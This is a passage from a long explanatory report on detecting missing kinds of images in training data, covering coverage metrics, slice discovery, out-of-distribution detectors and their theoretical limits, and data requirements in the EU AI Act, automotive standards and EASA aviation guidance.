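Neuron coverage has a more basic limitation for finding missing types of image, because it compares the test images only with the neurons that training has produced. If the company trains its recogniser only on photographs, the network may have no neurons that respond specifically to handwriting, and test photographs alone could activate every neuron. Coverage would then be 100%, as it was for the calendar program with no leap-year rule.

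Kim and colleagues also describe Input Domain Coverage, which does not use the tested network's neurons. A separate network compresses images into a short list of features, and a program counts which combinations of features the tests include. This measure correlates strongly with finding faults. It gives developers something like a list of attributes that nobody had to write, but the separate network learns those features from its own training images. If these are all photographs, it may not learn a feature that separates photographs from handwriting.

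### Grouping a model's errors

A slice is a group of images that share some property, such as dogs photographed at night. Slice discovery software groups labelled test images with similar embeddings, then looks for groups where the model has an unusually high error rate. Some versions then search for a phrase that describes each group, usually with a vision-language model.

Suppose the company labels 1,000 uploads from the school, 800 of them photographs and 200 handwritten words. The recogniser is wrong on 24 of the photographs and 180 of the words, so its overall error rate is 20.4%. If the handwritten words have similar embeddings, the program finds a group with an error rate of 90%, compared with 3% for the rest, even though nobody listed handwriting in advance. It might describe the group as "handwritten text".

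But the company needed correctly labeled examples of handwriting. Uploads from the wildlife park would include no handwriting, so there would be no handwriting errors to group. A slice also shows only where the model fails. The cause could be missing training images, wrong labels or an object too small to see.

The program can also miss a slice that is present. Suppose the embedding places 20 sketches of dogs among 380 photographs of dogs. If the recogniser misclassifies 12 of the sketches and 11 of the photographs, the error rate is 60% for the sketches but only 5.75% for the whole group, so the group would hardly stand out. This is more likely when embeddings cluster images by animal, as CLIP's did.

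### Comparing collections in words

If a company has unlabelled images from actual use, software can describe how they differ from the training set. VisDiff, a method from 2024, uses a language model to propose differences, such as "words written on paper", based on captions for a sample of images from both sets. A vision-language model then scores each proposal against the images to find which best separate the two sets.

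For the school, this comparison might reveal the handwriting in its uploads without anyone naming it or supplying the correct answers. For the wildlife park, it would turn up other differences, if any. But a difference in the images does not show that the model will make errors on them.

Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *From Modalities to Propositions*, go further by turning whole collections into statements that a program can count. Their method, which NVIDIA researchers developed with driving videos in mind, has five steps:

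1. A model describes each video in words.
2. A language model breaks the description into simple statements, such as "street is wet" and "vehicle waiting".
3. It removes details that don't matter for the task. By default these are colours, sizes and quantities.
4. Another program finds statements with similar wording, and a language model merges those that mean the same thing. "Person crossing the road" becomes "pedestrian crossing street", but "vehicle parking" and "vehicle yielding" stay separate.
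5. The remaining statements form a shared vocabulary, so a program can count how often each statement or combination occurs in each collection.

Chang and colleagues compared the training portion of a driving dataset with a test portion chosen for its difficult traffic. At pedestrian crossings, the training videos mostly showed the car stopping or waiting, while many of the test videos showed it continuing at a steady speed. The training videos also had too few highway exits where the road forked or merged. These descriptions are specific enough for a team to collect the missing videos. Chang and colleagues did not test whether models trained on the training videos made more errors in these situations.

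Counting combinations matters because each part of a rare situation may be common. A wet road, a red light and a pedestrian might each appear in thousands of videos but hardly ever together. But a program can list far more empty combinations than a team could use. *Coverage-Aware Semantic Representation Learning for Underrepresented Visual Concepts* (Ahammed, Cui and colleagues, 2026) found that 53.9% of the possible pairs of a species and a labelled feature had no training example in a standard set of bird photographs. Many of these gaps are probably harmless, because no bird of that species has the feature.

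Chang and colleagues' method takes its vocabulary entirely from the collected videos. If no collection includes snow, no statement about snow enters the vocabulary, so the program cannot report snow as missing. The descriptions also focus on what happens in a scene, so a photograph and a pencil sketch of a running dog could both become "dog is running". The default filter removes colours, which would make it hard to notice that a training set has no greyscale pictures. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that colour sometimes matters, as with a red traffic light, and let users change the filter.

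### How well models name types of image

Comparing collections in words works only if the model can recognise the relevant difference. Udandarao and colleagues tested this with 39 vision-language models. They used the generated pictures described above and a second set of real animal photographs and, for the artistic styles, pictures found on the web. The models had to choose the description that fitted each image, such as "A blurred image of an animal."

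The score for each image type was the share of its images that a model identified correctly, minus the share of other images that the model wrongly identified as that type. A model that recognises 60% of the sketches but also labels 10% of the other images as sketches scores 0.5. Guessing scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

The best model, which matches images to text as CLIP does, averaged 0.47 on the generated pictures and 0.50 on the others. The best model that answers in words averaged only 0.22 and 0.25. Across all models, the average for naming the animal in the generated pictures was 0.89. The models were fairly good at recognising tattoos, sculptures, pencil sketches and cartoons, but poor at recognising rotation, noise and changes in contrast. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones.

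A likely reason is that captions on the web often mention that a picture is a cartoon but seldom that it is noisy or rotated. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues searched the captions in a LAION collection of about two billion images for words describing each type. They then examined 100 matching images per type to see how many fitted the description. The models tended to do better on the more common types, with a correlation of 0.56 for the generated pictures and 0.49 for the others.

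This is a serious weakness for software that looks for gaps, because a web-trained model used to check web-collected images may be worst at recognising the types that the collection lacks. Training the model on more types helps mainly with those types. When Udandarao and colleagues trained CLIP further on eight of the types, without changing its image network, its score on those eight rose from 0.45 to 0.78, while its score on the other 19 barely changed, from 0.46 to 0.47.

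The 39 models date from 2023 or earlier, and current models are much more capable, so they would probably score higher. A developer can easily repeat the test for rotation, noise or contrast, because software can apply each alteration to the developer's own images and the correct answers are therefore known in advance.

### Asking a language model for suggestions

A language model can name types of image that appear in none of a company's collections, but the prompt needs to describe the intended use. If asked what pupils might upload to an animal recogniser, for example, it could list handwriting, crayon drawings, photographs of textbook pages and pictures of toys. Even with a good list, the company still has to find out which types are missing from its training data and which cause errors.

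A vision-language model can count the images of each suggested type in the training set, but rare types are hard to count, as DeepFace's inflated count of women showed. Suppose a model recognises 60% of pencil sketches and wrongly labels 1% of other images as sketches. In a training set of 10,000 images with 12 sketches, it would correctly label about 7 sketches and mislabel about 100 other images, for a total count of about 107. If the set had no sketches, the count would still be about 100.

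A person could correct this by looking at the 107 flagged images, which takes minutes. If none of them is a sketch, the set probably has very few sketches. If the set had 12 and the model had an independent 60% chance of recognising each one, the chance that it would miss them all is 0.4¹², or about 0.002%. The check is of little use if a model is little better than chance at recognising a type, as many of the 2023 models were with rotated images.

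The other way is to generate images of each suggested type and test the recogniser on them. This needs no examples from users, but the generated images have to match the request. *Blind-Spots-Bench* (Santelmo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested image generators on requests that are simple for people but hard for AI models, such as drawing a dog with five legs. The best generator, Gemini 3 Pro Image, succeeded on 54.8%. Ordinary requests are easier, but the types a developer most wants to test may be unusual for the generator too. If it draws every "child's pencil sketch" in the style of a professional illustrator, a recogniser could pass the test and still fail on real children's drawings.

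### Asking people to search for failures

People can search for weaknesses without an agreed list of image types or a program that measures similarity. Blind-Spots-Bench, for example, began when the teachers of a graduate AI course asked each student for five questions that seemed easy for people but that leading models failed around October 2025. This produced about 287 questions. The team removed duplicates and questions that were easy for models or too hard for people, which left 235.

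Only 18.2% of the questions, about 43, include an image and require an answer in words. The others use text alone or require the model to produce a new image. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the models that Santelmo and colleagues tested on the image questions, with 66.9%, and GPT-5.5 scored 58.7%. No model exceeded 57.1% on counting objects in an image or 41.7% on recognising attributes and patterns, although the 41.7% is based on only six questions.

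Failures found this way can soon go out of date. On the image questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 36.0% and GPT-5 scored 37.8%, far below their successors. Some of that difference arises because the students looked for questions that the leading models of the time got wrong. Santelmo and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may be biased towards the weaknesses of two models. They also had no human scores to confirm that people find the questions easy.

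The students looked for any kind of failure, and most of those they found involved skills such as counting, spatial reasoning and logic. Like the counting errors in OODBench, these are poor evidence about missing types of image. A company looking for these gaps would need to set a narrower task. It could ask pupils and teachers at the school to bring pictures of animals made in as many different ways as possible, and record which ones the recogniser gets wrong. The pupils would probably bring handwriting and crayon drawings but might not think of X-rays.

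## Can a system recognise an unfamiliar kind of image when it arrives?

Sometimes it can. A developer can add an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, a program that checks each image during use and flags those that seem unfamiliar, without first listing the training set's gaps. The system can then refuse to answer or pass the image to a person. Detectors work well when unfamiliar images look very different from the training images and much less well when they look similar. No detector can work for every kind of unfamiliar image.

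### Scores and thresholds

Most detectors score each image and flag it as unfamiliar if the score is on the wrong side of a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared nearly 40 methods and found that none was best on every dataset.

The simplest score is the model's confidence:

1. The animal recogniser computes a number for each label, such as 4 for dog, 1 for cat and 0 for horse.
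2. It raises e to the power of each number and divides by the total. This gives probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%.
3. The detector takes the largest probability and flags the image if it is below a threshold, such as 60%.

This photograph passes. If a handwritten slip produced 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, the largest probability would be 41%, and the detector would flag it.

Other detectors measure how far an image's embedding is from those of the training images. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which allows for how much the training embeddings vary in each direction:

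D(x) = the smallest value, over all classes c, of (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c).

Here e(x) is the image's embedding, μ_c is the average embedding of class c, and Σ describes the spread of embeddings within classes. Suppose each embedding consists of two numbers, which vary independently with standard deviations of 10 and 1. An image that differs from the average by 10 units in only the first number has a D of 1, while one that differs by 10 units in only the second has a D of 100.

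A third kind of detector uses a generative model trained to estimate how likely the training source is to produce a given image, and flags images with a low likelihood.

### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is a familiar image that the detector flags, and a miss is an unfamiliar image that it accepts. Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more suspicious than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

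The usefulness of a detector's flags depends on how common unfamiliar images are, which the AUROC does not reflect. Suppose a detector catches 95% of unfamiliar images and flags 5% of familiar ones. The table shows the results for 100,000 uploads.

| Share of uploads that are unfamiliar | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 19,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 83% |
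| 1% | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 2% |

In the last row, a person would have to check about 54 flagged images to find one that is unfamiliar. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1% for half the flags to be correct.

A developer can set the false-alarm rate using only familiar images, by choosing a threshold that flags, say, 5% of held-out photographs. The miss rate is harder to know because it depends on which unfamiliar images arrive. For example, a detector that flags 95% of fox images may still miss most images of handwriting.

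### Problems with confidence and distance

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither confidence nor distance measures whether an image comes from a different source. Low confidence means that the model gives no label a high probability, which can happen with an ordinary photograph of a half-hidden dog. A model can also be confident about an unfamiliar image. The dog and cat recogniser that relied on coat colour gave a greyscale dog a 92% probability of being a cat, so a detector based on confidence would have accepted the picture as familiar.

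Measuring an image's distance from the training data fails to identify it as unfamiliar when the network has not learned the features that make it unusual. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. The dogs' embeddings overlapped heavily with the cats' because training had not required the network to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

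They also tested how much a better distance measure could help four networks trained on ImageNet detect unfamiliar images. A simple classifier trained on the embeddings of both familiar and unfamiliar images could not fully separate them on the harder datasets. This classifier only approximates the best possible method, but its training included unfamiliar images, which a real detector would not have. Using only the most informative directions in the embedding space raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but choosing those directions required examples of the unfamiliar images. Directions that helped with one unfamiliar dataset also made detection worse on others.

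### Why house numbers can seem likelier than photographs

Likelihood can fail badly as a measure of familiarity, although it seems more direct. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on the small colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They then tested it on photographs of house numbers from SVHN. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image.

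| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training photographs | 3.39 |
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 3.46 |
| SVHN house numbers | 2.39 |
| A constant image | 0.59 |

On average, the model assigned an image of a house number a likelihood about 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a test photograph of the kind it had trained on. This is a gap of about 1.07 bits for each of the 3,072 numbers in an image, or about 3,300 bits in total. A detector that flagged unlikely images would therefore flag the photographs before the house numbers.

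Two other types of generative model made the same mistake, and averaging five Glow models did not help. But a model trained on house numbers did not rate the photographs as likelier.

Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the failure to the house numbers' pixel values, which vary less than the photographs' around roughly the same average. A simplified model shows why this matters. It treats each of an image's d pixel values as an independent draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The log-likelihood of an image is then a constant minus half the sum of its squared pixel values. For a familiar image, that sum is about d. Unfamiliar images with the same mean but half the standard deviation have pixel values closer to the peak of the curve, so their sum is about d/4 and their log-likelihood is higher by about (d − d/4)/2 = 3d/8.

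Glow is much more complicated, and Nalisnick and colleagues derived their result for a restricted version of it, using an approximation they call crude. But they confirmed one prediction, that the model would rate images as more likely when their contrast was lowered, which reduces their variance.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, give a more general explanation. If images come from a source Q and the model is M, then

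average log-likelihood = −KL(Q‖M) − H(Q).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖M), measures how poorly the model M fits an image source Q. The entropy, H(Q), measures how varied Q's images are. A source with little variety can therefore get a high average likelihood even if the model fits it poorly.

Suppose a familiar source produces one particular blank image 1% of the time and otherwise picks evenly from a million detailed photographs. A perfect model of this source gives the blank image a probability of 1% and each photograph a probability of about one in a million. If a faulty camera then produces only blank images, each one is about 10,000 times as likely under the model as any single photograph. The faulty camera's output has a divergence from the model of 6.6 bits and an entropy of 0, while the familiar source has a divergence of 0 and an entropy of 19.8 bits. The average log-likelihood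 is minus the sum of divergence and entropy, so it is −6.6 bits for the faulty camera and −19.8 bits for the familiar source.

Flaws in the models are probably also a cause. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that if house numbers never occurred in the training source, a perfect model would give them a likelihood of zero. *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models* (Kamoi and Kobayashi, 2019) identifies one flaw in many generative models, which map images to a bell curve with a single peak even though real images often form separate clusters, such as trousers and trainers. The model can then give a high likelihood to the empty space between clusters. When models trained on these two kinds of clothing used one peak per cluster, they gave unfamiliar handwritten digits a much lower likelihood. Kamoi and Kobayashi trained on small subsets of the data because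 the full collections would have needed many more clusters.

A detector can also take an image's log-likelihood under the model fitted to the training set and subtract its log-likelihood under a reference model, such as one trained on millions of unrelated images. The entropy of the new images then cancels out on average. But the result depends on the reference model, which brings in information from outside the training set.

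### The typicality test

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, proposed flagging images whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those with unusually low likelihood. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 flips is all heads, but that sequence would almost never occur. Almost every sequence that does occur has around 600 heads, because far more sequences have about 600 heads than have nearly 1,000. Similarly, the constant image had a very high likelihood, but a model trained on photographs would almost never generate one.

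The test works on batches of M images:

1. Compute the average negative log-likelihood of the training images.
2. Compute the same average for the new batch, and find the difference between the two.
3. Draw many batches of M held-out familiar images and compute their differences too.
4. Flag the new batch if its difference is larger than 99% of those from familiar batches.

The table shows the share of batches that the test flagged when the model was Glow.

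| Training images | Test images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |

The test solves the house-number problem for batches of ten, but it fails on some other pairs of datasets. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, even with 150 images per batch. When Glow was trained on photographs of celebrities' faces, CIFAR images had almost the same likelihoods as the faces, so no threshold on likelihood could separate them.

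Relying on batches is also a practical limitation, because a company's uploads arrive mixed, while each batch in these tests came from a single source. One handwritten slip among nine photographs would shift the batch's average only a tenth as far as a batch of ten slips would. Even if the test flagged the batch, someone would still have to find the slip.

### What no detector can learn

Every detector of unfamiliar images fails on some unfamiliar source, as *GradPCA* (2025) states in a theorem. For example, a detector might accept 95% of familiar images, while an unfamiliar source produces only images that the detector also accepts. If half of the incoming images are familiar and half come from this source, the detector classifies 47.5% of all the images correctly, slightly worse than random guessing.

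This leaves open whether a method could learn a suitable detector for each situation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) studied methods that learn only from familiar examples. They call detection learnable if a single method approaches the lowest achievable error as it gets more examples, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar sources under consideration. They prove that no method can do this if every possible pair is included, because some sources overlap and produce the same images. They also prove it impossible in some settings where the sources never overlap.

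Fang and colleagues show that, for ordinary fully connected networks and sources that never overlap, detection is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but that helps little in practice. If an image has 150,528 values, each with 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than 360,000 digits.

*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker requirement that allows the number of training examples to depend on the pair of sources. Detection can still be impossible even if the sources never overlap. If a share α of incoming images is unfamiliar, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α) for every such pair. When α is 20%, the limit is 16%, while a system that never flags anything is wrong 20% of the time.

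The proof relies on a finite sample being consistent with infinitely many pairs of familiar and unfamiliar sources. Suppose someone has secretly divided an enormous collection of images into two groups, one familiar and one unfamiliar, and a detector learns from 10,000 images in the familiar group. An image outside those 10,000 could belong to either group, because both possibilities fit the sample equally well. If the detector accepts such images, it will miss unfamiliar ones, and if it rejects them, it will also reject nearly every new familiar image. The sample can help the detector classify new images only if there is some assumption about how they relate to the sample.

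Garov and Chaudhuri examine several assumptions that could provide this connection.

| Assumption about the two sources | Learnable if the sample size can depend on the pair? | Learnable with one sample size for all pairs? |
|---|---|---|
| They never overlap | No | No |
| They are at least a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if familiar images lie in a region of known size |
| They never overlap, and the probabilities of one source change smoothly | Yes | Yes, if familiar images lie in a region of known size |
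| They never overlap, and every weighted average of familiar images is also familiar | No | No |
| As in the previous row, and familiar images are spread continuously | Yes | No |

If every unfamiliar image is more than some minimum distance τ from every familiar one, a simple detector can accept any image within τ of a training image and reject all others. It will never accept an unfamiliar image, and it will wrongly reject familiar images less often as the training set grows.

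It is difficult to know τ because the training images do not show how close future unfamiliar images will be, just as they do not show which gaps will matter. Distance in the embedding space must also separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. That assumption failed in the experiment with aeroplanes, cats and trucks, where dogs lay among the cats.

Detectors can score well on benchmarks despite these theorems, because the theorems cover every pair of sources that meets their assumptions, including the worst. A benchmark uses a few unfamiliar datasets, often very different from the familiar one. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real images and benchmarks have helpful properties such as separation. A high score is therefore good evidence about the benchmark's datasets and similar ones, but weak evidence about image types that nobody included.

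### Results for vision-language models

For detectors based on CLIP, "out-of-distribution" usually refers to images that match none of the class names the user has supplied, whatever CLIP saw in training (Miyai, Yang and colleagues, 2024, *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*). If the names are dog, cat and horse, a fox is out-of-distribution even if CLIP trained on thousands of foxes, while a sketch of a dog is in-distribution even if CLIP never saw a sketch. A flag from such a detector is therefore not evidence that CLIP's training set lacks a type of image.

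Some of these detectors compare an image only with the user's class names, while others add names of things the user did not list. Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) tested nine methods in *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among them.

| Test | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Older benchmark with very different images | 90.4% | 94.8% |
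| Older benchmark with more similar classes | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Closely related ImageNet classes | 67.4% | 81.0% |
| The same kind of test with renditions and corrupted photographs added | 62.3% | 75.1% |
| Wild animals photographed by automatic cameras | 57.6% | 78.7% |
| Buildings and land use in satellite images | 51.4% | 56.4% |

One test used closely related classes, so a Dalmatian might be familiar and a Great Pyrenees unfamiliar. Adding renditions and other altered images made all nine methods worse at telling familiar from unfamiliar. On satellite images, even the best method was close to guessing.

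The rankings also changed from test to test, and the method that did best on closely related classes did worst on the wild animals. A developer therefore can't safely choose a detector by its score on a standard benchmark. All nine methods use CLIP, a model from 2021, so the results are weak evidence about how well a current frontier model would detect unlisted classes.

### Rejecting or recognising a drawing

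A fox and a pencil sketch of a dog are both unfamiliar to the animal recogniser, but it should handle them differently. It should flag the fox, because none of its labels fits. For the sketch, users would probably prefer the answer "dog" to a refusal.

Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022), in *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that rejecting every image that shows covariate shift contradicts a primary goal of machine learning, to generalise beyond the training images. They propose testing whether detectors flag new classes while accepting known classes in new styles. Zhang and colleagues adopted this test for ImageNet and found it a significant challenge for all current methods.

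Detectors often react more strongly to a change in how a known class looks than to a new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, collected 31,807 images from 637 new classes that otherwise look much like ImageNet photographs. They compared these with ImageNet-R's renditions of known classes, matching the two sets by their distance from ImageNet in another network's embedding space. Newer detectors reacted more strongly to the renditions. Zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich did not change the network's answer, but two of the detectors scored the zoomed photograph as much more unusual.

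Covariate shift can still be a good reason to flag an image. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* gives the example of a system used at night, when the objects may be familiar but accuracy is likely to fall. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that the best response varies even within covariate shift, and proposes that detectors identify the kind of shift. For example, software might clean up a noisy photograph, but a handwritten word needs a model that can read.

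For known classes, the developer could decide whether to pass an image to a person based on the chance that the model is wrong. If a person's check costs 10 cents and a wrong answer costs a dollar, the check is worthwhile when that chance is above 10%. A recogniser that is right on 95% of sketches should then answer most of them, and one that is right on 40% should pass most of them on. The chance of an error is difficult to estimate for each image. According to Yang and colleagues, none of the newer detectors is better than the simple confidence score at identifying the images a model gets wrong.

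Flagged images can also help a developer find gaps in the training set, even if the detector misses most images of a type. Suppose it has a 30% chance of flagging each handwritten slip, independently of the others. The chance that it misses all of the first 20 is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so a person who reviews the flagged images would almost certainly see some handwriting. But if the recogniser is confidently wrong about nearly every slip, the misses are not independent, and the reviewer may never see any handwriting.

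## What do laws and safety standards require of image data?

European rules require developers to state what a system is for and show that the data suit that use, but not to list every kind of image the training set lacks. Safety standards for cars and guidance for aircraft also call for a written description of the conditions in which the system may operate. Such a description supplies the information about the wildlife park and the school that the training images could not. General-purpose models usually come without one, and the EU's detailed data requirements do not apply to them directly.

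### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its most demanding requirements for high-risk systems. These include AI for education, employment and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as medical devices. The animal recogniser would probably not count as high-risk, but if the same company built a system to mark scanned pages of handwritten exam answers, that system would.

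*Article 10*, the European Commission's online text of the Act's article on data, includes the changes that took effect in July 2026. The table applies the article's main requirements to the exam system.

| Paragraph | Requirement | Example for the exam system |
|---|---|---|
| 10(2)(d) | State what the data are supposed to measure and represent | The pages represent pupils aged 11 to 16 writing in ink |
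| 10(2)(e) | Assess the availability, quantity and suitability of the data needed | Count the pages from each age group |
| 10(2)(h) | Identify relevant gaps that prevent compliance, and ways to address them | Report that no pages come from 11-year-olds, and plan to collect some |
| 10(3) | Use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible for the intended purpose | Include neat and untidy writing from the pupils who will sit the exams |
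| 10(4) | Take account of the place and setting of use, as far as the purpose requires | Include the style of handwriting that local schools teach |

These requirements cover training, validation and test sets. A company may meet the quality criteria with a combination of datasets, so it could use a smaller dataset to fill a gap in its main one. If a system does not learn from data, the requirements apply only to its test set.

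Which gaps in the data matter legally depends mainly on the system's "intended purpose". The Act defines this as the use that the provider intends, including the conditions of use, according to the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documents. A training set without handwriting could therefore break the law if the company sells its system for handwritten exams, but the lack of handwriting is not a relevant gap if it sells the system only for typed answers.

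However, Article 10 sets no numerical threshold. A gap matters if it prevents compliance, and compliance requires "sufficiently representative" data, a phrase the article does not define further. The company still has to decide whether 200 pages from 11-year-olds are enough and whether to count left-handed writing separately.

### Delayed duties and unfinished standards

These duties do not apply yet, because an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, they will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the exam marker, from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems embedded in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in section A of the Act's first annex.

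One reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. The Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's general wording into specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes how such a harmonised standard gains legal force:

1. The standards bodies draft and publish it.
2. The Commission checks that it reflects the law.
3. The Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.
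4. Authorities then presume that a system complying with the standard meets the matching legal requirements, and have to prove otherwise if they disagree.

The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards had been published by then and the rest were still in development. The published standard covers quality management, meaning how a company organises its work.

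The draft standard most relevant to missing image types is prEN 18284, which covers the quality and governance of datasets. According to the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) of the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), it defines metrics and a methodology for properties such as representativeness and completeness. In February, the drafting group hoped to send it to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal, still listed it as under development in a July data sheet, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), along with a standard for evaluating computer vision systems.

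An earlier outline in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* (Davenport, 2025) lists sections on planning a dataset, handling raw data and labels, releasing and maintaining the dataset, and using it in AI. In the last section, Davenport stresses that test data should be semantically independent, presumably because test images that closely resemble training images would inflate the score. Davenport, who led the working group, also asked for more expert input, especially on dataset governance.

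A finished standard could specify how to calculate completeness, but the result would still depend on which attributes someone had listed. A presumption of conformity would make the company's legal position safer without showing that its list was complete.

### Road vehicles

Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, so Article 10 does not apply to them directly. Future rules under those laws must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. In the meantime, carmakers rely largely on international standards, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

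These standards start from the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions a developer designs an automated system to work in. An ODD can specify types of road, speeds, weather and times of day. Suppose a developer considers three kinds of light, four kinds of weather and three kinds of road. That makes 36 combinations, so collecting 500 images of each would require 18,000. If the ODD covers only motorways by day, in clear weather or rain, two combinations remain and 1,000 images would be enough.

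The car must also detect when it is leaving its ODD. It can check many of the conditions without image recognition, for example by using a clock for the time and a map for the type of road. It needs cameras and other sensors to check for other conditions, such as unusual objects on the road, so it may need a detector of unfamiliar images, with all the weaknesses of such detectors.

ISO 21448 (2022) deals with hazards that arise even though no part has broken, for example because a camera system cannot recognise what is in front of it. It divides driving scenarios into four groups:

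| Scenarios | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| Known and not hazardous | Confirm that the system handles them |
| Known and hazardous | Reduce the risk, by improving the system or restricting its use |
| Unknown and hazardous | Search for them, and argue that the remaining risk is acceptably low |
| Unknown and not hazardous | Nothing specific, though testing may reveal some of them |

A developer could easily fail to list a hazardous scenario such as a baby sitting in the road. ISO 21448 does not require a complete list. Developers look for unknown scenarios through expert analysis, varied simulations and long test drives, and keep watching for them after the cars go on sale.

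A test drive that meets no unknown hazardous scenarios puts an upper limit on how often they occur. If they occur at random at a rate of r per kilometre, the chance of meeting none in n kilometres is about e⁻ʳⁿ. At a rate of one per million kilometres, a fleet would have a 5% chance of meeting none in 3 million kilometres. If it drives that far without meeting any, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below one per million kilometres.

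As with the missing mass, this holds only if the test drives resemble later use. Three million kilometres driven in summer give no bound on the rate in snow. Excluding snow from the ODD removes that problem, provided the car actually stops operating when it snows. Observers also have to notice each hazard, which is harder when the car fails to detect an object but does not hit it.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) takes a similar approach to AI components. Engineers specify, build, check and maintain a dataset like any other part of the car. They derive the data requirements from the safety requirements and the intended conditions of use, then look for shortcomings such as missing scenarios. A dataset is therefore complete only relative to its written requirements. Systematic checklists such as CV-HAZOP can help engineers improve those requirements.

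### Aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper on machine learning in systems that assist people or work alongside them. In the paper, a dataset is complete if it covers the operational design domain (ODD) as fully as the data requirements specify, and representative if its main characteristics have about the same distribution as the inputs the system will receive.

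A representative dataset can still miss conditions the system must handle, and adding images of them can make it unrepresentative. Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and its operational design domain (ODD) includes snow-covered runways, which make up one landing in 10,000. A random sample of 10,000 landings would be representative, but there is about a 37% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) that none of them would involve snow. If none do, adding 500 images of snowy runways fills the gap, but snow then makes up 4.8% of the images, almost 500 times its share of real landings.

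The developer can deal with this by measuring accuracy separately on snowy and clear runways, then weighting each result by how often pilots meet those conditions. High overall accuracy would not be enough, because the system could fail on every snowy runway and lose only 0.01 percentage points from that figure.

Writing the operational design domain (ODD) is the harder task. In *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA*, Werner (2025) notes that EASA uses the ODD to guide data management but does not tell developers what format or method to use for it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner (2026) still describes defining the ODD and tracing it through to the neural network as a key challenge. Without a traceable link, an engineer may know that the aircraft will land at dusk but have no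 record of whether anyone turned this into a requirement for images.

EASA has also supported a two-year, EU-funded research project, described in its *MLEAP Final Report*. One of the project's three main tasks covered completeness, representativeness and rare "corner cases".

EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07, which responds to the AI Act's high-risk requirements, sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. According to a statement in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency would limit how critical to safety the first AI systems may be and would not let safety-related systems keep learning in service. The first restriction reduces the harm from a gap in the training data that everyone missed. The second keeps the network in the aircraft the same as the one that passed the tests, although the images it receives may still change.

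### Refused photographs in Thai clinics

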